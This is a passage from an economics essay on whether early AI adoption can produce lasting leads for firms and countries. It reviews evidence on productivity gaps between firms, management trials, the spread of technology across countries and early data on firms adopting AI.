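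They estimate that halving a model's error rate takes about 90 times as much training compute. At that rate, nine times as much compute would cut errors by about 29 percent, for example from 7 to 5 percent. Once both developers have cut their error rates tenfold, the rates are 0.7 and 0.5 percent. That difference is negligible for Alder, whose staff check every quote. It matters much more to a company that wants AI to work unsupervised through thousands of steps, where one mistake can ruin the result. The hardware loop is therefore most plausible for long, unsupervised work and weak for tasks that cheap models already do nearly perfectly.

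### What survives

Despite these objections, the deployment and hardware tests still describe how a small lead begins to grow or shrink. Even if each effect is too weak to sustain a lead alone and technology is spreading to followers, the effects together can still make the lead grow. A country or firm therefore does not always need self-improving AI to pull away. The simulated frequencies of extreme dominance, however, deserve little weight.

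Only about one in twenty runs without self-reinforcing technology reached a hundredfold gap, even with very generous values for learning and uptake, AI that replaces all human labour, and catch-up that never strengthens. This result is fairly robust because the assumptions behind it mostly favour the leader. More than half of the runs without self-reinforcing technology converged, but convergence can be so slow that the leader is still well ahead a generation later, as the "stable gap" shows.

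Whether the lead grows in the model also depends heavily on the speed of catch-up, for which there is better evidence than for β or ρ. If gaps in technology and deployment each halve in two years, βρ must exceed 0.12 for the lead to grow, but if they each take ten years to halve, a βρ of 0.005 is enough.

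## Productivity gaps between firms

Several decades of company records show how quickly followers have caught up with leaders. The records cover older technologies, but most of the firms in them are ordinary businesses like Alder and Birch, which buy their technology and have to learn to use it.

Firms differ greatly in productivity even when they make the same kind of product. Syverson (2010), in *What Determines Productivity?*, reports that within narrowly defined American manufacturing industries, a plant at the 90th percentile of productivity produces on average 1.92 times as much from the same measured inputs as a plant at the 10th percentile. He also cites Chang-Tai Hsieh and Peter Klenow, who found that the same ratio averages more than five in China and India.

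Gaps in output per worker are wider, partly because some workers have more machinery than others. According to Conversable Economist's *The dispersion of high and low productivity firms within an industry* (2019), the same comparison gave a ratio of about four in American factories in 1977. *The great dispersion in energy productivity between firms* (De Lyon and Dechezleprêtre, 2025) reports an average ratio of five across nine countries. Large gaps have therefore existed for a long time and in many places. This gives some support to premise 3, because competition should have closed most of the gaps if know-how were easy to copy.

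Better workers explain part of the difference. Fox and Smeets (2011), in *Does Input Quality Drive Measured Differences in Firm Productivity?*, studied eight Danish industries in which the ratio was 3.27. The ratio fell to 2.68 when they accounted for workers' schooling, experience and pay. This drop is about a sixth of the gap, measured in logarithms.

### The widening since 2001

The best-known study of how these gaps change is *The best versus the rest*, first published in 2016 by the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries. Dan Andrews, Chiara Criscuolo and Peter Gal collected the accounts of firms in 24 countries. They defined the global frontier as the most productive 5 percent of firms in each industry, typically about 80 companies.

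Between 2001 and 2013, output per worker grew by 2.8 percent a year at frontier manufacturing firms and 0.6 percent at other manufacturing firms. In services, the figures were 3.6 and 0.4 percent. At those rates, the ratio of frontier firms' output per worker to that of other firms rose by about 30 percent in manufacturing and 46 percent in services. About three-quarters of the widening had happened by 2007. After that, growth slowed to around 1 percent a year at frontier firms and stopped at other firms.

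The OECD has since repeated the calculation for 2003 to 2020 in *A reflection on the past 10 years, and future priorities*, and found that the gap still widened. In *Rewiring Europe's Productivity Framework*, Van Ark (2026) writes that growth at the global frontier has stayed fairly strong and may have accelerated, while the gap between leading and lagging firms in Europe has grown.

The trend is less steady within countries. CompNet's *Firm Productivity Report* (2025) compares the top and bottom tenths of firms in ten European countries. The gap between them was widest around 2012, narrowed between 2015 and 2018, and widened again in 2020, when the pandemic hit weak firms hardest. Less productive firms can evidently narrow the gap for several years, even while the world's most productive firms are pulling away.

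A wider productivity gap between firms does not necessarily make a country richer. In the OECD study, a rise of about 35 percent in an industry's gap was associated with about 3.5 percent lower TFP across the industry. *Diagnosis and policy action for sustainable and inclusive productivity growth* (Cho, Criscuolo and colleagues, 2024) reports that growth tends to be faster after the most productive firms pull away from the rest, and slower after the least productive fall further behind. Premise 5, the claim that firms' leads add up to national leads, is therefore more plausible where leaders are innovating than where weak firms are stagnating.

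### Market power and missing assets

Researchers rarely see what individual firms charge, so they measure output by revenue. If Alder raised its prices by 10 percent and kept all its customers, it would look more productive without having learned anything. Part of the widening gap could therefore reflect higher markups (a markup is the ratio of price to the cost of making one more unit).

The OECD economists estimated markups by comparing what labour adds to output with labour's share of the firm's income. For example, if 10 percent more labour would raise output by 7 percent, and wages take half of value added, the estimated markup is 0.7/0.5, or 1.4. Rising markups at the frontier did not explain the divergence in TFP in manufacturing, and they explained less than a third of it in services.

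This correction is rough because it assumes that all firms in an industry use labour in the same way. A firm that automates its sales office pays less in wages and can look as if it had raised its markup. The correction then removes a real productivity gain. Syverson adds that efficient producers tend to charge lower prices, so revenue figures usually understate differences in physical efficiency. Markups cast serious doubt on the exact size of the gap in services, but they probably don't explain most of the widening.

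Assets missing from the data are harder to deal with. The OECD's capital figures leave out most spending on training, brands and organisation, so the returns on that spending show up as total factor productivity. Because of the productivity J-curve, comparing a leader that has finished building intangibles with a follower that has just begun would overstate the real efficiency gap, though it would correctly show that the leader owns assets the follower lacks.

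### How long the same firms stay ahead

A productivity gap between the best firms and the rest can last for decades even if no firm stays ahead for long. The OECD economists chose the frontier firms anew each year, so the frontier's productivity growth partly reflects new firms replacing those that fell behind. The argument about early adopters, however, requires the same firms to stay ahead.

To measure this, economists relate each plant's TFP to its own TFP a year earlier. In logarithms,

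expected lead next year = ρ × lead this year

where ρ (rho) measures persistence. It would be 1 if leads never faded and 0 if each year were a fresh start. Syverson reports estimates of 0.6 to 0.8, including those he made with Lucia Foster and John Haltiwanger. The table applies them to a plant that starts out 1.92 times as productive as another.

| ρ | Share of the lead left after five years | Ratio after five years | Share left after ten years |
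|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 8% | 1.05 | 1% |
| 0.8 | 33% | 1.24 | 11% |

Even with ρ at 0.8, meaning that a firm keeps 80 percent of its productivity lead each year, only a third of the lead remains after five years. A decline of 20 to 40 percent a year is about the rate at which Corrado and colleagues assumed that R&D and firm-specific resources depreciate. The overall spread in productivity persists because new successes and failures keep pushing firms apart. With ρ at 0.8, the spread stays constant if the typical new shock each year is 60 percent as large as the spread.

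However, noise in the data makes ρ hard to interpret. Suppose a fifth of the variation in measured TFP comes from accounting errors and luck that last only a year, while the rest is permanent. The estimate of ρ would again be 0.8, even though real productivity leads would never fade.

Turnover among the most productive firms can show roughly whether leads fade or last. Assuming productivity follows a bell curve, if leads fade by 20 percent a year, about a third of the firms in the top 5 percent should have been there two years earlier. If leads are permanent and a fifth of the variation is noise, the share should be about half.

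Among service firms, the OECD economists found that the share rose from 33 percent in 2001–03 to 43 percent in 2011–13. The earlier figure fits leads that fade quickly. The later one would fit either a ρ of about 0.86, which leaves nearly half of a lead after five years, or a mixture of lasting leads and noise. Frontier firms have become harder to dislodge, but even in 2011–13, 37 percent of frontier firms had ranked outside the top fifth of their industry two years earlier.

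### How fast laggards catch up

*Last but Not Least* (Berlingieri, Calligaris and colleagues, 2024) examines the low end of the productivity range using official records from 13 countries between 1995 and 2014, which cover small firms much better than the OECD's company accounts do. The table shows typical values for firms ranked by output per worker. The last column shows the same firms a year later, excluding those that closed.

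| Rank in industry | Output per worker (middle group = 1) | Average age in years | Change in the same firms' output per worker after a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bottom 10% | 0.21 | 10.4 | +46% |
| 10–40% | 0.64 | 12.4 | +9% |
| 40–60% | 1.00 | 13.7 | −1% |
| 60–90% | 1.52 | 14.6 | −7% |
| Top 10% | 3.33 | 14.4 | −16% |

On average, the firms at the top lose ground and those at the bottom gain it. Some of this movement is only firms recovering from a bad year or coming off a good one. But if leaders had the strong tendency to speed up that premise 2 requires, it should still be visible in the top row, and it isn't.

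Firms' ages also count against premise 2, because if accumulated know-how were decisive, most frontier firms should be old. Firms in the top tenth are less than a year older than those in the middle group, although the gap is nearly three years when Berlingieri and colleagues rank firms by TFP. Age is an imperfect measure of know-how, since an old firm may have adopted a technology late.

Laggards grow faster the further behind they are, much as Nelson and Phelps supposed. If the frontier is 10 percent further ahead, laggards' output per worker grows about 1.8 percentage points a year faster, and their TFP about 1.3 points faster. Young laggards catch up more quickly than old ones. Many of them are probably new firms still learning their business, so their progress is weaker evidence about an established firm like Birch. Firms that fail drop out of the growth figures, which makes catching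 up look easier than it is.

### Trials of better management

These patterns do not establish that know-how causes a productivity lead. Well-run firms may also have better locations, richer customers or more luck. Stronger evidence comes from cases in which some firms received better methods for reasons unrelated to how well they were already run.

Nicholas Bloom and four colleagues ran the best-known experiment of this kind between 2008 and 2010, and described it in *Does Management Matter?* (2013). They studied Indian firms that wove cotton fabric and had 28 plants between them. Consultants spent a month diagnosing problems in each of 20 plants. In 14 of these, chosen by randomly selecting firms, they stayed another four months to help put 38 standard practices in place, such as recording defects, maintaining looms on a schedule and tracking yarn stocks. The other six received only the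 diagnosis.

Productivity in the plants that received the full programme rose by 17 percent within a year. The practices were not secret, and factories elsewhere had used them for decades. Competent outsiders transferred a useful part of them in five months, which is evidence against a strong version of premise 3.

Bloom, Mahajan and colleagues (*Do Management Interventions Last?*, 2020) returned to the plants nine years after the experiment. The treated plants had dropped about half of the practices they had adopted, but they still used many more than the comparison plants. If the loss was steady, it was about 7 percent a year. At the 40 percent annual rate that Corrado and colleagues assumed for firm-specific resources, only about 1 percent of the adopted practices would have remained.

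This is good evidence that organisational know-how can last longer than standard depreciation rates imply. It is weaker evidence about AI, because a method for maintaining looms stays useful as long as the looms do. The number of practices in use also doesn't measure their value.

There is less evidence on later performance. Innovation Growth Lab, which collects trials of business policies, reports that the treated firms had cut their workforce by a quarter and were running 26.7 percent more looms per employee. These figures are uncertain because there were only 17 firms. In a brief on the same visit, Bloom and colleagues note that neither the increase in looms nor the fall in workers was statistically significant on its own.

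One result favours premise 2. According to Innovation Growth Lab, firms that received the full programme were more likely to be using consultants years later, and had improved areas the programme did not cover, such as marketing. Learning to manage one part of the business may have made them better at improving others. But any such effect was too weak to prevent the loss of half the original practices.

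Michela Giorcelli studied a much larger case in *The Long-Term Effects of Management and Technology Transfers* (2019). In the 1950s, as part of the Marshall Plan, the United States paid for Italian managers to visit American factories and learn their methods. It also helped Italian firms buy modern American machines. An unexpected budget cut then reduced the area the programme covered, so only some of the eligible firms could take part. Using records on 6,065 firms, Giorcelli compared those that could take part with similar firms outside the reduced area.

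Firms whose managers made the trip increased their sales, employment and productivity relative to firms that missed out, and the gains kept growing for at least 15 years. Firms that received only machines improved temporarily. Firms that received both gained more than the sum of the two separate effects. This is consistent with premise 1, since the machines were worth more to firms that had also changed how they worked.

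Catching up with more advanced firms, rather than a compounding lead, could explain why the gap kept growing for 15 years after a single study trip. Italian firms were far behind American ones, and a manager who had seen an American factory could spend many years introducing methods that already worked. This kind of progress slows as a firm nears the frontier. An early AI adopter has no more advanced firm to copy and must discover most of its improvements itself, so the Italian result probably overstates how long the adopter's lead would keep growing.

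### Why useful practices spread slowly

The Indian firms had not adopted these practices on their own, even though Bloom and his co-authors estimated that the practices raised yearly profits by about $300,000 a plant. The main obstacle was a lack of information. Owners had not heard of some practices and doubted that others would be profitable in their own factories. Neighbouring firms managed without them, which seemed to confirm the owners' doubts.

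Badly run firms could survive for years alongside well-run ones, which would ordinarily have expanded and driven them out of business. The owners hesitated to trust managers from outside the family, so the time that family members could give limited how far a good firm could grow.

Keeping the practices also took effort. Bloom and colleagues found that plants most often dropped them because a manager had left or the directors had too little time. This fits Eisfeldt and Papanikolaou's view that key employees hold much of a firm's organisation capital. If Alder's sales manager leaves, Alder may lose part of its system even if Birch gains nothing.

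By the time of the follow-up, many practices had spread to other plants of the same firms, but few to other firms in the study. A common owner could see the results, order a change and send someone to explain it. Birch has none of these advantages. It might notice Alder's lower prices, but it wouldn't know which of Alder's practices made them possible.

### Have intangibles slowed catch-up?

Less productive firms' catch-up appears to have slowed. OECD economists estimated how much faster a firm's total factor productivity grows when the firm is further from the frontier. This effect was almost 30 percent weaker in the most recent years they studied than in the late 1990s, and most of the decline had happened by 2007.

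Several economists attribute widening productivity gaps to changes in how knowledge spreads. Ufuk Akcigit and Sina Ates, whose work Berlingieri and colleagues summarise, built a model in which lagging firms can learn from leading ones. They found that a decline in this learning explains these gaps, higher markups and the falling number of young firms better than any other force they considered. One possible cause of the decline is that leading firms buy patents to keep rivals from using an idea.

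In their model, slower diffusion also weakens the leader's effort. Followers with little hope of catching up invest less, so leaders face little threat and have less reason to innovate. Such a lead can last a long time because both sides have slowed down. Premise 2 instead describes a leader that improves faster because of what it already has.

Maarten De Ridder gives intangibles a more direct role. Software and similar assets cost a lot to create but little to reuse, so firms that are good at using them can produce each unit more cheaply. Rivals that lack this ability cannot match their prices and have less reason to innovate. He finds that these differences can explain slower productivity growth, fewer new firms and more market power. James Bessen similarly links software that large firms develop for their own use to rising industry concentration and a smaller risk that a newcomer will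 overtake an industry's leaders.

Differences between industries fit these accounts. Andrews and colleagues found the widest divergence in information and communication services. Berlingieri and colleagues found that productivity gaps are larger, and laggards catch up more slowly, in industries that use more digital technology and skilled labour. The slowdown is worse in countries where many workers are over- or underqualified for their jobs, where small firms pay much more than large ones to borrow, and where governments fund less business research.

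These comparisons cannot show that intangibles cause the productivity gaps, because digital industries differ from others in many ways, including how easily a firm can serve a worldwide market. But the role of skills and credit suggests that followers lag partly because of their own circumstances. If so, better training or cheaper loans could help them catch up sooner, even if the leader shares none of its know-how.

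Weak competition is the main rival explanation. The OECD economists found that the gap widened much more in industries where governments had done least to remove barriers to competition. They calculated that if governments had reformed retail and professional services as quickly as telecommunications, the increase might have been up to 50 percent smaller. Firms more than ten years old that made losses year after year had also become more likely to survive. A weak firm that can stay open without improving has little reason to learn from the best firms, even if their methods are easy to copy.

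This explanation and the one based on intangibles are compatible. Regulation can't easily explain why the divergence was widest in computer services, where barriers are fairly low, and intangibles alone don't explain why it varied so much with reform. The difference matters for Alder because a lead that depends on protected markets can disappear when the rules change.

Neither explanation requires compounding. In the framework that Berlingieri and colleagues use, the logarithm of the long-run gap is inversely proportional to the speed of catch-up. If that speed falls by 30 percent and nothing else changes, a 2.5-fold gap eventually grows to about 3.7-fold, an increase of 48 percent, and then stops growing. The OECD recorded a similar increase in services and a somewhat smaller one in manufacturing. The gap also widened more slowly after 2007, as it would if it were approaching a new stable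 level, although the financial crisis makes that evidence hard to interpret.

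## Productivity gaps between countries

Comparing countries tests the argument over a much longer period than comparing firms, because some countries adopted steam power, electricity and the telephone generations before others. Country comparisons also bear directly on premise 5, the claim that firms' leads add up to national leads. Economists have measured how late each technology arrived in each country, how much the country then used it, and what happened to incomes.

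### Late arrival and light use

*An Exploration of Technology Diffusion* (Comin and Hobijn, 2010) estimates when 15 technologies reached 166 countries over the past two centuries. On average, a country adopted a technology 45 years after its invention, though newer technologies spread faster. Differences in adoption account for at least a quarter of the differences in income per person.

*If Technology Has Arrived Everywhere, Why Has Income Diverged?* (Comin and Mestieri, 2017) separates when a technology arrives in a country from how much the country uses it. Comin and Mestieri traced the use of 25 technologies, from mechanised spindles to the internet, over time in 139 countries. For telephones, for example, they measured the number of lines relative to national output. The curves have nearly the same shape everywhere, rising steeply after the technology arrives and then more slowly. A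 country's curve lies further to the right if the technology arrived later, and lower if the country uses the technology less even after allowing for the late start, which Comin and Mestieri call a lower intensity of use.

New technologies now reach countries sooner after they are invented. The average lag fell from 130 years for spindles to 6 years for the internet, and lags shrank faster outside the West. But the gap in how intensively Western and non-Western countries use new technologies has widened. On the fitted trend, non-Western countries used a technology invented in 1820 about 55 percent as intensively as Western countries did, and one invented in 1983 only about 24 percent as intensively.

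Comin and Mestieri then put both trends into a growth model to see how much of the history of incomes the trends could reproduce. The economic historian Angus Maddison estimated that the ratio of Western to non-Western income per person grew by a factor of 3.9 between 1820 and 2000.

| Case | Growth of the income ratio, 1820–2000 |
|---|---|
| Maddison's estimates | 3.9 times |
| Model with both trends | 2.95 times |
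| Lags and intensity both stay at their early levels | 2.1 times |
| Lags shrink as observed, intensity stays at its early level | Almost no change |
| Intensity diverges as observed, lags stay at their early level | 3.5 times |

With both trends included, the model reproduces about three-quarters of the increase. The fourth row matters most for AI. If poor countries had kept up with rich countries in how much they used each technology, their faster adoption would have returned the income ratio almost to its 1820 level by the end of the twentieth century.

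This is good evidence for premise 1, because access alone evidently brings much less than a technology's full benefit. It does not identify what was missing, because intensity of use reflects anything that limits a technology's use after it arrives, including taxes, bad roads and scarce credit. Comin and Mestieri do not try to explain why intensity diverged. Poverty alone could also reduce use, since richer people buy more cars. But when they allowed demand for technology to rise faster than income, intensity still diverged at nearly the same rate.

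The simulation cannot show whether the West's lead compounded because, by assumption, all countries in the model eventually grow at the same rate. In Maddison's figures, Western countries grew 0.58 percentage points a year faster than the rest before 1913 and 0.93 points faster from then until 2000. The lead widened for 180 years, so it was certainly durable, and for most of that time it showed no sign of levelling off.

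### Does the pattern hold for digital technology?

*How Do New Technologies Diffuse?* (Fink, Menéndez and Raffo, 2026), an update by the World Intellectual Property Organization, suggests that the gap in use may be closing for the newest technologies. It adds electric cars, solar and wind power, and three generations of mobile networks to the data. Developing economies still use the average technology about 53 percent as intensively as advanced economies do. The gap is narrower for technologies invented after 1990, and developing economies are 35 percent ahead for 4G networks.

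The post-1990 group includes only mobile networks, though, and the data for them measure access rather than use, counting everyone who lives within reach of a signal, whether or not they own a phone. Fink and colleagues estimate intensities of only 43 to 50 percent for personal computers, mobile phones and the internet.

Kenny and Yang, in *Technology and Development*, found that countries converged strongly in the technologies people consume, but more slowly and only partially in the technologies firms use for production. Chatbots, like mobile coverage, are consumer technologies, since almost anyone with a smartphone can open one. A gap between countries is more likely to persist in how businesses use AI.

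Management is one plausible reason for productivity gaps between countries. In *Management as a Technology?* (2016), Nicholas Bloom, Raffaella Sadun and John Van Reenen scored everyday practices, such as setting targets and monitoring results, at more than 11,000 firms in 34 countries. They attributed about 30 percent of the differences in total factor productivity between countries to these practices. That estimate depends on an assumption about how much a better score raises productivity, and the trials that measure this effect directly, like the one in Indian weaving plants, cover few firms. Even if the true share is half as large, management would explain a substantial part of the gap, and a country cannot import it the way it imports machinery.

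### Countries that caught up

Some late adopters have nevertheless narrowed the gap with the frontier. By Maddison's estimates, Japan's income per person rose from about a fifth of the American level in 1950 to about four-fifths in 1990. South Korea's rose from less than a tenth in 1950 to about half in 2000, and China's from about a twentieth in 1978 to about a fifth in 2008. Comin and Mestieri use Maddison's list of 17 Western countries, which includes Japan. Grouping this successful latecomer with the early leaders makes the past look slightly more favourable to early leaders than it was.

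Until the 1990s these countries looked like exceptions, because economists found that poor countries as a whole were not catching up with rich ones. Kremer, Willis and You (2021), in *Converging to Convergence*, repeated the comparison with 25 more years of data, checking countries' growth in each decade against their income at its start. Between 1985 and 1995 richer countries grew faster, and income gaps, measured in logarithms, widened by about 0.5 percent a year. Between 2005 and 2015 the gaps narrowed by about 0.7 percent a year.

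At a convergence rate of 0.7 percent a year, a gap takes about a century to halve, so a country with a tenth of the leader's income would still have less than a third of it after 100 years. Earlier studies found that countries with similar policies and institutions converge at about 2 percent a year, which halves a gap in 35 years. Both rates are evidence against a lead that compounds without limit, but a lead could still last for generations at either rate.

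Part of the convergence came from slower growth in rich countries. Kremer and colleagues found that the richest quarter of countries grew fastest in the 1980s and slowest after that. *The New Era of Unconditional Convergence* (Patel, Subramanian and Sandefur, 2021) puts more weight on faster growth in the developing world. The Center for Global Development calculates that 65 percent of the countries that were poor in 1990, and 82 percent of those with middle incomes, have since grown faster than the average rich country. *Convergence from Above* (Imam, 2026) argues that a gap can narrow because the richest countries fall back towards a lower path. If AI revived growth in the leading economies, that kind of convergence would stop, even if poor countries kept growing as fast as before.

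Acemoglu and Molina (2022), in *Comment*, dispute that anything changed. They argue that each country may be heading for its own long-run level of income, which depends on its institutions and other lasting features. After allowing for this, they found that about 88 percent of countries were converging towards their own level, at a speed that had been stable for decades. They attribute the apparent trend to a statistical bias that varies over time. Kremer and colleagues answer that a study of convergence should compare these country-specific levels, and that the levels have themselves moved closer together since the 1990s. Their answer is persuasive for judging national leads, because a follower that moves steadily towards half the leader's income has not caught up.

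### Convergence stalls

Kremer and colleagues warned that the convergence might be temporary, and the years since have been worse for the poorest countries. According to the World Bank, the gap in income per person between low-income and advanced economies widened by about 10 percent between 2019 and 2025. An article on interest.co.nz reports that the G7 rich economies' share of world output exceeded that of the BRICS, a group of large emerging economies, by 57 percentage points in 2000 and 25 points in 2016, but that the BRICS have stopped catching up since then.

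The average also hides large differences. The Global Development Institute at the University of Manchester calls the trend without China and India "hidden divergence". *Are the Poorest Catching Up?*, by Cust, Collier and Rivera-Ballesteros, puts growth in income per person since 1990 at 0.8 percent a year in Sub-Saharan Africa and more than 6 percent in East Asia. At these rates, income per person over 30 years would rise by 27 percent in Sub-Saharan Africa and nearly sixfold in East Asia.

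The World Bank's June 2026 forecast, as described in Tribune's *World Bank warns 2020s could become a ‘lost decade’* (2026), points to weak growth, debt, falling investment and repeated global shocks, so there is little reason to blame the leaders' technology for the reversal. In nearly 60 percent of countries affected by conflict, income per person in 2025 was still below its pre-pandemic level.

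### Was early adoption the cause?

South Korea's growth shows that an early start in industry is not decisive. When Korea was divided in 1945, the North inherited most of the peninsula's heavy industry and electric power, while the South was mainly agricultural. The two shared a language, culture and history, yet within a few decades the South was far richer. Different institutions and policies outweighed the North's head start.

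Evidence from many countries points the same way, though less clearly. *World Technology Usage Lags* (Comin, Hobijn and Rovito, 2006) measures how many years earlier the United States had used each of ten technologies as intensively as other countries did at the time of the study. Many countries were several decades behind, and those late with one technology tended to be late with the others. This suggests an economy-wide cause, such as schooling, law or access to credit. But it also fits a version of premise 2 in which experience with one technology makes the next easier to adopt, as when a country with reliable electricity can install computers sooner. Correlations between lags are not enough to distinguish these explanations.

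The policies and institutions associated with growth have also changed. Kremer and colleagues examined 20 measures that they could compare over time, including schooling, investment and the quality of government. Between 1985 and 2015, poor countries moved closer to rich ones on 17 of them. Some of these measures also stopped predicting growth over that period. Countries that scored one standard deviation higher on political rights in 1985 grew, on average, 0.6 percentage points a year faster over the next decade, but by 2005 this relationship had almost vanished.

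Kremer and colleagues do not claim to know whether better policies raised incomes or higher incomes improved policies. Acemoglu and Molina doubt that institutions have become less important. When they compare each country with its own past, they find that democracy raises income at least as much as it did at the start of the period.

Early adoption therefore looks more like a result of a country's strengths than an independent cause of its lead, although the two probably reinforce each other. If an American lead in AI rests on flexible firms, skilled workers and easy access to finance, it may last as long as the United States keeps those advantages, whoever adopted AI first. A rival that acquired them could catch up despite starting late, as several East Asian countries did.

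### From leading firms to leading countries

A country's productivity is the average productivity of its firms, weighted by their number of workers. Suppose that in one country a few frontier firms have a productivity of 4 and the rest have a productivity of 1, while in a second country every firm has a productivity of 1.3. If the frontier firms employ 5 percent of the first country's workers, its average is 1.15, which is lower than the second country's even though it has the most productive firms. If they grow to employ 20 percent, its average rises to 1.6, which is higher than the second country's.

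National leads therefore depend on whether the best firms expand or others learn from them, and both can fail. The well-run Indian weaving firms could not grow beyond what family members could supervise, and less productive firms have been slower to catch up since the late 1990s. Israel spends a larger share of its income on R&D than any other country, 6.0 percent in 2022, but economists have long described its economy as divided between an outstanding technology sector and a much less productive remainder. Comin and Mestieri (2014) point out that most companies in most countries do no significant R&D and are well behind the frontier. These companies need access to better technologies that already exist, which a handful of national champions does not automatically provide.

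Firms also carry know-how abroad. After 1995, productivity accelerated in American industries that use a lot of information technology, but not in their European counterparts. In *Americans Do IT Better* (2012), Bloom, Sadun and Van Reenen found that American multinationals in Europe got larger productivity gains from IT than other multinationals there. British establishments also began to get more from IT after American companies took them over. The advantage came from American firms and how they managed people, so it was not confined to the United States.

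If Alder opens a branch abroad and installs its quoting system there, the branch's output counts towards the host country's gross domestic product (GDP), and its staff learn the system. The productivity gap between the two countries narrows, but the profits go to Alder's owners, so some of the income still flows to the leading country. Whether Alder's lead becomes a national lead therefore depends partly on whether one measures what a country produces or what its residents own.

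People carry know-how across borders too. Morris Chang worked at the American chipmaker Texas Instruments for 25 years before he founded TSMC in Taiwan in 1987, and American AI companies now depend on the chips TSMC makes. AI talent is already spread across rival countries. The Council on Foreign Relations' *AI's Economic Winners* (2026) reports that Chinese organisations employ about 37 percent of the world's top AI researchers and American ones 32 percent.

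Given these cases, premise 5 is weaker than the premises about firms. It is most plausible for a country with a large home market, strong competition and workers who change jobs easily, because know-how then spreads within the country before it spreads abroad. The United States has most of these features, but know-how that spreads easily among American firms can also spread abroad through their foreign branches.

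### Which countries use AI

Microsoft estimates the share of people in each country who used generative AI during a half-year, which is one of the broadest measures of AI use. The worldwide figure rose from 15.1 percent in the first half of 2025 to 16.3 percent in the second. The United Arab Emirates and Singapore were near the top, and the United States came 24th. The Council on Foreign Relations attributes the two small states' high rankings to fast internet and training in digital skills, and considers deploying AI fairly independent of developing it.

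Microsoft also reports that AI use rose from 22.9 to 24.7 percent in richer countries, which it calls the Global North, and from 13.1 to 14.1 percent in the Global South. The gap widened from 9.8 to 10.6 percentage points, which Microsoft describes as a growing divide. The ratio between the two rates stayed at 1.75, so on these figures poor countries are neither catching up nor falling behind in relative terms, though six months is too short to establish a trend.

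Data from individual AI services show a similar pattern. The White House's *The Revolution of Artificial Intelligence* cites Anthropic's finding that Israel and Singapore use Claude most per person, and a separate estimate that the United States accounts for 19 percent of ChatGPT's traffic. Middle-income countries accounted for half of the world's generative AI use in 2024, a large share relative to their economies. But they have about three-quarters of the world's people, so their use per person was still far lower than in rich countries. Low-income countries accounted for less than 1 percent, partly because many people there lack electricity.

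All these measures mainly record access and casual use. Microsoft's measure counts someone who asks a chatbot for a recipe once in six months the same as a programmer who runs agents all day. In the history that Comin and Mestieri reconstructed, gaps between countries in access to technology closed while gaps in intensity of use widened. America's rank of 24th is therefore weak evidence of how much its businesses gain from AI, as is Singapore's high rank that its businesses have reorganised around it.

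### A second Great Divergence?

In January 2026, the White House Council of Economic Advisers asked in *Artificial Intelligence and the Great Divergence* whether AI could separate nations as the Industrial Revolution did. Historians use "Great Divergence" for the period when industrialising countries pulled away from the rest. The paper leaves the question open, acknowledging that the effects of AI are uncertain and that the past 25 years brought "a great convergence". It also sets out the Trump administration's plans for American dominance in AI, so its choice of evidence deserves some caution.

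That evidence consists mostly of American leads in investment, computing power and models. The table combines figures from the White House's later version of the paper with Microsoft's ranking.

| Measure | Position of the United States |
|---|---|
| Private AI investment, 2024 | $109 billion, against $9 billion in second-placed China |
| AI computing capacity, May 2025 | About 74 percent of the world total |
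| Quality of the best models | First, with seventh-placed Israel 11 months behind |
| ChatGPT traffic | 19 percent of the world total |
| Share of people using generative AI, late 2025 | 24th |

The US has an enormous lead in AI inputs, such as computing capacity and private investment, but a much smaller lead in AI use. Some figures also overstate the lead. The estimate of computing capacity comes from data that cover only 10 to 20 percent of the world total, and the private investment figures exclude the Chinese government's spending on AI, which the White House estimates at $56 billion in 2025.

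After 1820, Western incomes grew only about 0.75 percentage points a year faster than incomes elsewhere, but they did so for 180 years. The Council of Economic Advisers lists forecasts that AI will raise GDP by between 1 percent and more than 45 percent, mostly over about a decade. If AI added 7 percent to American output over ten years, which is Goldman Sachs's forecast for the world, and nothing to output anywhere else, it would raise American growth relative to other countries' by about 0.7 percentage points a year, almost as much as the West's advantage after 1820.

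After ten years, however, the ratio of American to foreign income would have risen by only 7 percent. Even a gain of 45 percent that no other country shared would be small beside the original 3.9-fold increase. AI could cause a divergence as large as the old one only if the difference in growth lasted for generations. In the nineteenth century, long delays in the spread of technology helped sustain that difference. Comin and Mestieri estimate that technologies from around 1820 reached non-Western countries about 42 years later than they reached Western ones. AI models now reach most countries within months, so a similar divergence would have to come almost entirely from differences in how countries use them.

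Industrialising first did not give Britain a lasting lead. By the early twentieth century, the United States had overtaken it in income per person. The Great Divergence opened a gap between the countries that adopted industrial technology and the rest, but the leader among the adopters changed. If AI follows this precedent, it is more likely to widen the gap between the United States and Mali than the gap between the United States and Germany or China.

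Resources mattered as well as know-how. Kenneth Pomeranz, the historian whose book the Council cites for the term, attributes much of Western Europe's lead over China to conveniently located coal and to land in the Americas. The closest modern equivalents are chips, data centres and electricity. If these stay scarce and concentrated, countries could diverge even where skill in using AI spreads easily, but the cause would be the hardware loop in RAND's model rather than an advantage in organisation.

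The Council deliberately leaves out AI that could do every human task, the case in which delays would cost the most. It cites a 2001 estimate by the economist Robin Hanson that output could then grow by 45 percent a year. At that rate, a one-year lag would leave a country with about 31 percent less income than the leader.

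## What AI adoption data show so far

The historical evidence on productivity gaps comes mostly from studies of looms, telephones and office computers. Economists can now study companies that have adopted AI, although much of their data describes the AI of a few years ago. The argument requires adopters to pull ahead of companies that don't use AI. Premise 2 also requires adopters with a lot of know-how to gain faster than adopters with little.

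### When the gains arrive

Productivity has recently grown faster at American public companies that invested more in AI. Babina, He and Jiang (2026), in *Canaries in the Gold Mine*, measured a company's AI investment by its employees with AI skills, which range from older machine learning to today's agents. Long (2026), in *Fact of the Week*, a note from a Washington think tank, reports that if a company's share of AI staff grew by one standard deviation more than another's, its sales per worker grew by 6.2 percentage points more between 2018 and 2024, and its total factor productivity (TFP) by 7.5 points more, or about one extra point a year. Babina and colleagues found no such gain over the previous decade.

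If the extra growth continued at the TFP figure, the more heavily invested company would be 27 percent ahead after 20 years. But six years of data are not enough to distinguish a lasting difference in growth from a one-time improvement spread over those six years, which would leave the company permanently ahead by at most 7.5 percent. Babina's *Understanding Firms' AI Efforts and Their Economic Impact*, a short summary of the research, reports that the gains build gradually over several years, which is consistent with either case.

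The lack of gains in the 2010s also has two possible explanations. AI may not have been good enough before 2018, in which case companies that hired AI staff in 2010 gained little from their eight-year head start. Or their early work may have built know-how that produced gains only later, as premise 1 would predict. Comparing companies that invested equally after 2018 but differently before could show which explanation is right.

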